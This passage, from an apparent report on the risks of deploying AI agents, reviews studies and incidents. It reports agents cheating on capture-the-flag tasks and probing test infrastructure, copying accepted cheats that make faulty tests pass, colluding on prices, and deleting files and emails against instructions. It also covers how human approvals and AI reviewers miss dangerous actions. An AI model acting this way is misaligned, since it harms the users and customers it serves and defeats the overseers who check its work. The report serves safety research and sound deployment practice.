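Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not prevent all these failures. They compare the systems to organisations, which can fail badly even when every member is competent. They also tried redesigns, such as describing each agent's role more clearly and changing how the agents work together. With the same model, success rates rose by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points.

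These gains are better evidence for the importance of settings than the 44% is, because the "system design" category includes cases where an agent ignored the task specification, which the builder may have written well. When Cemri and colleagues swapped one model for another, the number of failures in this category changed by 39%. Many of the failures therefore depended on the model as well as the design.

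The shares also depend on how people sort the failures. In the first round, three annotators labelled five logs and reached an agreement score of only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then rewrote the definitions until the score reached 0.88. Trained people can therefore apply the categories consistently, but they can still agree on the wrong cause. *MAESTRO* (2026), another study of multi-agent systems, reports that AI judges also disagreed about why the same run had failed.

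Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it did not achieve its objective. Most such failures harm nobody, so the shares describe unreliable software better than dangerous software. They also tested old models, such as GPT-4o, and the shares may differ for newer ones.

### Changing the model and the setting in one experiment

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the tasks differ. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by varying the model and the instructions on the same tasks. It tested 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag puzzles, using the same agent software throughout. The agents had internet access, and solutions to the puzzles were online.

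Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second, a plain instruction, told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the answer. The third, a strict version, listed the forbidden actions, stated that the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded.

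| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | no valid runs | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Average of all models tested | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

A few sentences of instruction reduced cheating by about three quarters on average. The number of puzzles solved honestly rose from 132 to 174 out of 506, so the instructions did not make the agents less capable. This strongly supports the organisational view, because deployers can write such instructions with almost no effort.

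But individual models differed widely from these averages. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated more than any other model when nobody had told it not to, and never under the strict instruction. The same instruction barely affected Grok 4.20 and made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For someone using Opus 4.8 without instructions, adding the strict one would have cut cheating by 65 points, while switching to Sonnet 4.6 would have cut it by 48. For someone using Grok 4.20, switching models would have helped much more than changing the instruction. The effects of the model and the setting therefore vary across deployments.

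Small differences in the table mean little, because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition and a single puzzle changes a model's rate by 4.3 points. The definition of cheating matters more, because agents given no instruction had a search tool and had not been told not to look up solutions. Some of the 33% may therefore reflect agents not knowing the rule rather than being willing to break it. A shop that never tells its agent which records are off limits creates the same ambiguity.

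Detection is also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the first judge of every log, but it was also one of the models tested, and it had the second-lowest overall rate of cheating. Pattern-matching software and human reviewers checked its verdicts, which makes serious bias in its own favour less likely. AISI treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judges by planting shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

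Efroni's benchmark also tests whether instructions prevent exploits that whoever wrote them did not anticipate, since a shop cannot list every trick in advance. Listing a trick may not prevent it either. Kouremetis and colleagues found that the cheating that remained under the strict instruction shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, although the instruction prohibited both. They recommend instructions as a first layer of protection, backed by controls such as cutting off internet access. Those controls are also settings, so configuration can offer protection beyond what instructions provide.

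### What incident databases and surveys count

Experiments show what models do in situations researchers have set up. People use incident databases and surveys to find out how often such situations arise at work. These sources differ in who collects the cases and what counts as a case.

The AI Incident Database is public and accepts submissions. Its material on the interruption at Amazon includes a blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). The title attributes the outage to the agent, but the text identifies excessive permissions as the root cause and later reports that Amazon called it "user error". Someone counting incidents by cause could therefore attribute this one to the agent or to how people configured it. The post also describes a second AI-related outage as fact, although Amazon had denied it.

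Outsiders know about the Amazon case because a newspaper reported it. If the company had only recorded it as a user error in its internal files, nobody would have had much reason to submit it to a database about AI. Such databases probably miss many similar incidents, and so contain too few cases in which bad settings were a major cause. Companies' own records will include these cases, but labeled as user error even if the model contributed. Counting labels therefore cannot settle the dispute, even with thousands of cases.

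Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of AI misbehaviour that users described on public websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI classifier labelled 43% of the incidents as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorised access, and one incident can have several labels. It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The project describes its entries as "reports, not verified events".

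All the categories describe something the agent did, with none for a wrong permission or a missing approval step. The collection would therefore make agents look like the source of the problem even if bad settings caused every case. Its contributors are also mostly people who write about software online. It would not include a customer who received a wrong refund, or the millions of uneventful runs needed to calculate a failure rate.

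*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection, takes 18 of its cases from its compilers' own tests of AI models, so its size depends partly on how much testing they did. They found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and they conclude that routine monitoring could have caught every incident listed. This finding is encouraging but limited, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to be listed.

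Surveys can reach companies that never publish their incidents. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey associated with Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Dataiku has a commercial interest in companies worrying about control of their agents, though that does not make the figure false. "Gone rogue" could describe either a model that ignored a clear instruction or an agent that did what its faulty settings allowed.

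The figure also counts firms rather than runs. Suppose a firm uses its agent 10,000 times a year and each run has an independent one in 10,000 chance of going wrong. The probability of at least one failure in the year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, so most such firms would have a failure to report even though about 99.99% of all runs went well. A firm with one bad run would also give the same answer as a firm with a thousand.

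A better study would draw a random sample of runs from many companies, compare the settings in each with what the managers had intended, and record any harm. It would have to include uneventful runs and examine what caused the incidents labeled "user error". Databases and surveys do not provide these figures, so some of those in the next calculation are invented.

### Dividing the risk between the model and the setup

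Suppose that harm occurs only when a setup error exposes a run to danger and the agent then behaves badly. The risk is then a product:

risk = share of runs exposed by a setup error × share of exposed runs that end in harm

For the second factor, the example uses 80% for an older model and 30% for a better one, which are roughly the rates of severe harm for Mythos 5 and two newer models in Anthropic's simulated exercise. These rates are probably much too high for refunds. The exposure rates, 2% of runs with a careless setup and 0.5% with a careful one, are invented.

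| | Older model (80%) | Better model (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Careless setup (2%) | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Careful setup (0.5%) | 0.4% | 0.15% |

A shop that makes both improvements reduces its risk from 1.6% to 0.15%, a drop of 1.45 percentage points. How much of this drop comes from the model depends on the order, because the second improvement has less risk left to remove. If the shop changes the model first, the model removes 1.0 point and the setup removes 0.45. If it fixes the setup first, the setup removes 1.2 points and the model removes 0.25.

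One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders. This gives the model 0.625 points and the setup 0.825, for a total of 1.45. The average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide what several people produce together. Its even split of the overlap is only a convention.

The setup has the larger effect here only because the shop can cut exposure by a larger proportion than the harm rate. Better settings cut exposure to a quarter of its original level, while the better model cuts the harm rate to three eighths. Changing one invented number would reverse the result. If better settings could only halve exposure, from 2% to 1%, the averages would be 0.75 points for the model and 0.55 for the setup.

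The formula also simplifies real deployments. Kouremetis and colleagues found that an instruction can change the second factor while the model stays the same, so that factor does not depend on the model alone. Exposure can be deliberate rather than an error. Runs are also not always independent. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents copy cheating from one another.

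The main source of risk therefore depends on where a company starts, what it can change and at what cost. A company that already uses the better model can gain only by improving its setup, but one that has made neither improvement should compare their costs. Suppose it handles 100,000 cases a year, the better model costs an extra $20,000, and improving the setup costs $60,000. Changing the model first would prevent 1,000 harmful runs at $20 each, while improving the setup first would prevent 1,200 at $50 each. The model is the better first purchase, even though the setup has the larger average share.

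After that purchase, the work on the setup would prevent only 450 further harmful runs, at about $133 each. If a harmful run costs the shop $50, the shop has no financial reason to do the work. That remains true even if each harmful run also costs customers $100, which would bring the combined loss to $150, more than the cost of preventing it.

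## Tracing the second- and third-order effects of a configuration choice

The calculation above counted only the harm during a run. A setting also changes how people and other agents behave afterwards, and their responses can matter more than the direct effect. But anyone can connect almost any setting to a disaster by adding enough steps, so the analysis should record how strong the evidence is for each one.

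### A procedure

1. Name one setting and the alternative it replaces.
2. State its direct effect, with a number if possible.
3. Ask how staff, customers, rivals and other agents will respond, including responses that would reduce the harm.
4. Ask what happens if many organisations choose the same setting.
5. Mark every link as measured, plausible or speculative.

A link is measured if someone has observed it in a similar setting and compared it with what happens otherwise. It is plausible if it has a known mechanism or evidence from a different kind of work. Anything weaker is speculative. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, uses a similar scale, on which even the top grade applies only to the setting studied.

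Suppose the refund shop's employees used to judge claims alone, and the agent now recommends a decision that an employee confirms or changes. The direct effect is that each employee handles 60 claims a day instead of 20. Employees may then stop looking closely at the photographs, and customers may have their own agents write the claims. Rivals may copy the arrangement to match the shop's speed, and if most shops do, new employees will rarely judge a claim unaided. In the first week, the shop would see only the rise from 20 to 60 in its records.

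Marking the links also stops a long chain from seeming more likely than it is. If a chain has four links, and each has a 70% chance of holding when the previous ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of holding.

### Assistance, lost skill and weaker supervision

Setting up an agent so that a person stays involved can become a weaker safeguard over time. If the agent does the difficult part of the work, the employee gets less practice and may eventually be unable to tell when the agent is wrong.

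In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate such problems across many occupations. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and had a language model generate up to five risk scenarios for each. Of the resulting 8,356 scenarios, 30.6% described erroneous actions, such as an agent misreading data or giving bad advice. Another 21.3% described capability erosion, the loss of workers' skills. Most of the erosion scenarios were about workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces.

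The risks differed with how the organisation used the agent. Automation, in which the agent does the task without a worker, accounted for 91% of the scenarios about financial losses and more than four fifths of those about operational failures. Assistance accounted for 97% of those about capability erosion. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that automation concentrates risk in the organisation and assistance in the worker. Job losses, which fall on workers, are an exception because they came almost entirely from automation, but only 82 scenarios involved them.

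A language model generated the scenarios, so these shares don't measure how often harm occurs. The 21.3% is the share of scenarios in which the model described lost skill, after the researchers had instructed it to consider how people interact with agents. Forty-five workers rated a sample of scenarios about their own occupations at about 4 out of 5 for plausibility. The collection is therefore a good list of things to check, but only studies of people can show whether skill is really lost.

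In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers completed two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged about 50% and the others 67%. The quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts, which are the skills someone needs to check an agent's code.

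*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, on fractions, people who had lost access to an AI assistant solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for people who had never had one. But this experiment excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The second experiment screened everyone before the AI became available, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so reduced effort may explain part of the difference.

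Help from AI does not always have this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. In the second fractions experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons do not prove that the way they used it caused the difference, but they suggest that a company could protect skill by having its agent explain the evidence in a case before recommending a decision.

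All of these studies concern people who are learning or practising for minutes or hours. The best evidence about experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. After Polish clinics introduced such software, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the criticisms of this result. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

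A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. The earlier result is contested and this small trial points the other way, so the loss of an established skill is plausible but unproven.

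The next link, from lost skill to worse supervision of an agent, is also only plausible. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), existing evidence does not isolate whether a change in practice alters people's later ability to detect errors on their own. Managers could easily miss a decline in that ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overpredicted how well they would do without it. The refund shop has the same difficulty, because its records show only how well the employee and the agent do together.

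Even a manager who foresees the loss may decide to accept it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors a skilled person catches while it is working, and the less reason the organisation has to pay for practice. In their numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker finds 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The excellent checker is still cheaper overall, so the organisation has made no mistake by its own standards. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate the size of the effect in real organisations.

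Retraining after the failure doesn't solve the problem, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have an effect. By the fourth month, after three months of losses, staff have 0.9³, or about 73%, of their original skill. An organisation that needs a certain level of skill throughout must start with about 1.37 times that level.

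The third-order effect, still speculative, would be a shortage of people who can check agents at all. Competition might bring this about even if nobody wanted it. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills "rusty", and another said that people who avoided AI would fall behind those who used it. Two interviews cannot establish a trend in a profession. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that most studies measure individuals over minutes to weeks and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations.

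### A shortcut that other agents copy

Many companies have several agents work on the same project and share their results. A natural setting is to accept an agent's code automatically when it passes the tests. The direct effect is faster work. Many programmers would not consider this setting reckless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers who oversee agents often assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

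In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid studied how other agents respond when the accepted code is a cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Each was told not to use workarounds, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

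Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To test whether the record caused the difference, Vaid also planted cheats in it. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no cheat and 86% when it contained one accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%.

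Some agents cheated even when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. When the instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 of these agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. The sentence was true and looked harmless, and a manager reviewing the instructions would probably have left it in.

Rejecting cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents probably copy for two reasons. An acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also contains code that passes a test honest code cannot pass, so agents can still see how to cheat after a rejection has removed the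 permission.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted correct code. No work was labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiment fixed the behaviour of only the planted agents, so this gap is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

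The timing of a warning matters. After a warning in a team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted.

Experiments have measured whether coding agents copy a cheat they have seen accepted, and the results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, however, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. It remains unknown how often a first cheat arises in companies' own teams of agents.

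The link is plausible for other work. Suppose the shop runs ten refund agents that share a log of solved cases. If one agent falsely promises that the money is on its way and the case is counted as solved, that false promise will be in the log as a successful example for the other nine.

It is less clear whether the habit would last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The experiments did not test the effect of training a later model on accepted cheats, so a permanent change in the models remains speculative.

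### Sensible agents in the same market

The third chain involves more than one company. A shop might have an agent set its prices and instruct it to maximise profit over the long run, as most owners would want. The effect depends on how rivals have instructed their own agents.

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. If both keep their prices high, each earns $100 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns $150 for one week, but then the other responds and each earns $70 a week. Undercutting therefore gains $50 once and loses $30 in every later week. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keeping the price high is the better choice if 30 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 50, or equivalently if δ is at least 0.625. An agent that cares only about this week will undercut. One that cares enough about future weeks will keep its price high, so two such agents can keep prices high without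 communicating.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market with agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or impatient by setting the time horizon in the agents' instructions.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
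| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

With the same long-term instruction, prices were 10% above the competitive level when the rival was impatient and 22% above it when the rival was also patient. Inspecting one shop's settings would therefore not reveal how much its customers will overpay. More encouragingly, the table also shows that the markup largely disappeared with five sellers and shrank when the agents had different time horizons or data. But using models of different sizes did not help, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

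Companies began using language models to set prices too recently for much field evidence to exist, but studies of older pricing software support the same conclusion. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that such software raised sellers' margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists several more studies that suggest pricing algorithms raise prices, including one on rented housing in the United States. Researchers have therefore measured the link for older algorithms and for language models in simulations, and it is plausible for language models in real markets.

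In financial markets, the bigger worry is that agents will all sell at once. Suppose 100 funds each tell a trading agent to sell a share if its price falls by 3%, and each sale lowers the price by a further 0.1 percentage points. The rule protects any one fund against large losses. But if bad news causes a fall of 5%, all 100 funds sell and the fall grows to 15%. If the funds had spread their thresholds evenly between 3% and 23%, only 20 would sell and the fall would stop at 7%. In this invented example, the danger comes from the similarity of the rules, not from a fault in any of them.

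Something like this has already happened with simpler programs. An essay published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The crash shows that automated traders can amplify one another's actions, but not how agents based on language models would behave. They might react more alike if many firms use the same few models, or less alike if firms give them different instructions.

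The Bank of England takes the risk seriously but describes it as a possibility. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that in April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, though this was changing quickly. By then the Bank was planning to test whether agents would follow one another in selling during periods of stress (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that agents that react in unison might require new regulation, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* reports (Constantin, 2026).

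In November, committee member Jonathan Hall said that trading agents could collude as well as amplify volatility, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, the committee warned that agents responding to similar information could make it harder to find buyers and sellers when markets are under pressure, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. On the scale used here, a market crash caused by AI agents is plausible.

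### What a deployer could have foreseen

A deployer can reasonably be expected to foresee an effect if studying its own staff, agents and records would reveal it. Loss of skill meets this standard. Psychologists have warned about it since at least 1983, and Gan and Gan describe how other industries guard against it. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter. Every few months, the refund shop could have employees judge a sample of claims without the agent and compare the results with earlier ones. This would also help distinguish lost skill from approval fatigue, in which people who could still spot an error stop looking for it.

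A company could also have foreseen that its agents would copy a shortcut, but only by testing them while they could see one another's work. If it had tested each agent alone, it might have seen something like the 7% rate of cheating and considered that acceptable. The test should include a shared record containing an accepted cheat, because agents copied accepted cheats most often, although many also copied cheats that the record had rejected or left unlabelled. It should also use the team's real instructions, since one sentence about acceptance was enough to produce cheating without any example.

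Higher prices are harder to foresee. The shop would notice that its margins had risen, but it might credit the agent with good pricing, since it cannot see what instructions its rivals have given. Developers cannot easily foresee the effect either. SIPRI points out that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact with those of other companies. A shortage of skilled staff across a profession is also hard to foresee, because each employer sees only its own vacancies.

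Foreseeing such an effect also does little good if the deployer acts alone. Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation's controls can prevent some failures between agents, which affects who should be responsible for preventing them. In the trading example, a fund that fully understood the danger and told its agent not to sell would reduce the fall only from 15% to 14.9%, and it would still own the shares.

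## Setting up an agent safely, and what settings cannot fix

A deployer can do a lot to limit the damage an agent does to the deployer's own systems, even though a single fund can do little about a market crash. Suppose the refund shop sets up a second agent to maintain its database of 200,000 customers. The agent merges duplicate records, corrects addresses, deletes customers' records when they ask, and sends the shop's accountant monthly totals. A wrong merge could send one customer's parcels to another, and a wrong deletion could be permanent.

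Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Hostile text may redirect it, or the model may pursue a goal of its own. The shop can't know in advance which it will face, so its settings have to work against all four.

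### Defining the task and a way to stop

A manager might tell the agent to "clean up the customer list". In a similar case described by Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. It would be safer for the shop's manager to tell the agent to merge two records only if the surname and email address both match, and to delete nothing unless the customer asks. Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

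Precise limits mainly prevent overeagerness. They take time to write, and the agent will have to ask about cases the manager did not foresee. The agent may also ignore the limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and in 56 the model had not followed an explicit instruction. An early warning sign is when an agent fills in details nobody gave it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

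The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In Anthropic's replays, having one made models much more likely to abandon an impossible task. Without one, an agent can respond to a fault elsewhere by taking drastic steps. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that agents were much more likely to choose an unnecessarily powerful tool after a simpler one had failed. If the shop's address-checking service is down, the database agent should be able to mark the task as blocked and stop.

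With this arrangement, the agent will sometimes give up on work it could have finished. The arrangement fails if the stop command is broken or nobody reads the list of blocked tasks, so the shop should test it with an impossible task before launch. Repeated attempts at the same step are a sign of trouble. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

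### Granting the fewest permissions

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because much of an agent's value lies in choosing its own steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into five levels. For the database agent, they might look like this:

- tools: the agent can edit records and share files, but it has no payment tool;
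- steps: it can use the merge tool only while it is working on duplicates;
- arguments: it can share files only with the accountant, and it can change an address but not a date of birth;
- data: the records it sees leave out card numbers;
- delegation: a helper agent that checks postcodes receives only postcodes.

Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. The limits also block some work, lead to more requests for access and cause some delay, so people under pressure tend to loosen them. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

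Such loosening is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the tool's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A list of permissions that only grows is therefore an early sign of failure. The shop could remove any permission that the agent has not used for a month. At OpenAI, administrators set certain limits on the Codex agent that employees cannot override (OpenAI, 2026).

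### Separating the test copy from the live database

Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent attempted to migrate a live database, a change that can alter how all of its records are stored. To make such a mistake harmless, the shop can have the agent practise on a copy filled with invented customers, using a login that does not work on the real database. Before every test, the shop should also try that login on the live system to confirm that it fails. Anthropic admitted in August that its security tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and it now wants testers to verify that configuration each time.

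The shop has to maintain the copy, and strict isolation can block legitimate work. The separation has failed if an invented customer appears in the live database or a real customer appears in the copy.

A test copy can also be too unlike the real thing. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explained that the method had worked on a small "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that the software replaced the agent's history with a summary, which left out the instruction to wait. A trial with 100 invented customers might likewise reveal nothing about how the shop's agent will handle 200,000 real ones.

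### Asking a person to approve

Some of the database agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending a file or permanently deleting a record. Requiring approval for these can stop a dangerous action whatever its cause, if the reviewer recognises the danger. There is now good data on how people use approvals, though most of it is about programmers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably switched from approving actions to watching the agent work, although they may also have been giving it harder tasks. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off, and users approved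 97% of the requests they saw.

That 97% does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor working for Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of them blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as approval fatigue would predict. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, so the exact figures may not apply to the shop's employees.

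*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a person. If the shop's database agent takes 10,000 actions a day and needs approval at the same rate, its reviewer gets one request every 40 seconds for eight hours and reaches the fiftieth after 33 minutes.

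The time each decision takes depends on what the reviewer sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when volunteers saw a short description of the action, and 33.2 seconds when the screen also connected the action to the agent's earlier steps. The table applies these times to the database agent and uses the share of irreversible actions, 0.8%, from Anthropic's analysis of its customers' agents.

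| What a person approves | Requests a day | Time with a short description | Time with earlier steps shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 45 hours | 92 hours |
| Actions outside the agent's permitted area | 720 | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

These totals are rough because they multiply medians and because the shop's own share of irreversible actions could be higher. But approving every action would take at least five full-time employees, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

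The quicker screen is also much less safe. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and 24% when they saw the connected steps, because a harmless-looking step can complete a forbidden sequence. Suppose the database agent asks to send a file called "report" to the accountant. The recipient and the tool are allowed, but the request doesn't show that several steps earlier the agent copied individual customers' details into the file, which should contain only totals.

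A complete log of the earlier steps also helped, reducing unsafe approvals to 32.5%. Connecting the steps reduced them further, but that difference may be due to chance. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe ones, so they are likely to be less alert.

### Alternatives to approving every step

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether they can monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic above supports its argument.

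People can instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Some approved each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11, but people using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. The shop's manager would therefore be better protected by choosing "never" for changes to payment methods than by choosing "ask".

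A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as one way to reduce fatigue. The manager might approve a list of 3,000 pairs of records to merge. People do seem to read plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them, though perhaps often for reasons other than safety. But approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it.

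A second model can also review the requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automatic reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer method in four of these cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three, so the person had to make three decisions instead of 720. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its paid testers had seen but, as Willison points out, let the other 11% through.

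An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer never sees what an agent does inside its permitted area, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which for the shop would include permanent deletions.

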